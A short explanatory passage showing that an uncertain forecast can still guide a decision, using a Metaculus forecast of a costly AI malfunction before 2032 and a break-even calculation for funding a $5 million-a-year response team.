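A doubtful forecast can still be usable if a large error in it wouldn't change the decision. For example, the Metaculus forecast of an 80% chance of a deadly or billion-dollar AI malfunction before 2032 is equivalent to about 23% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A response team that cost $5 million a year and saved $100 million in such a failure would be worth funding if the yearly chance of one were above 5%. The 23% figure could therefore be more than four times too high and the team would still be worth its cost.
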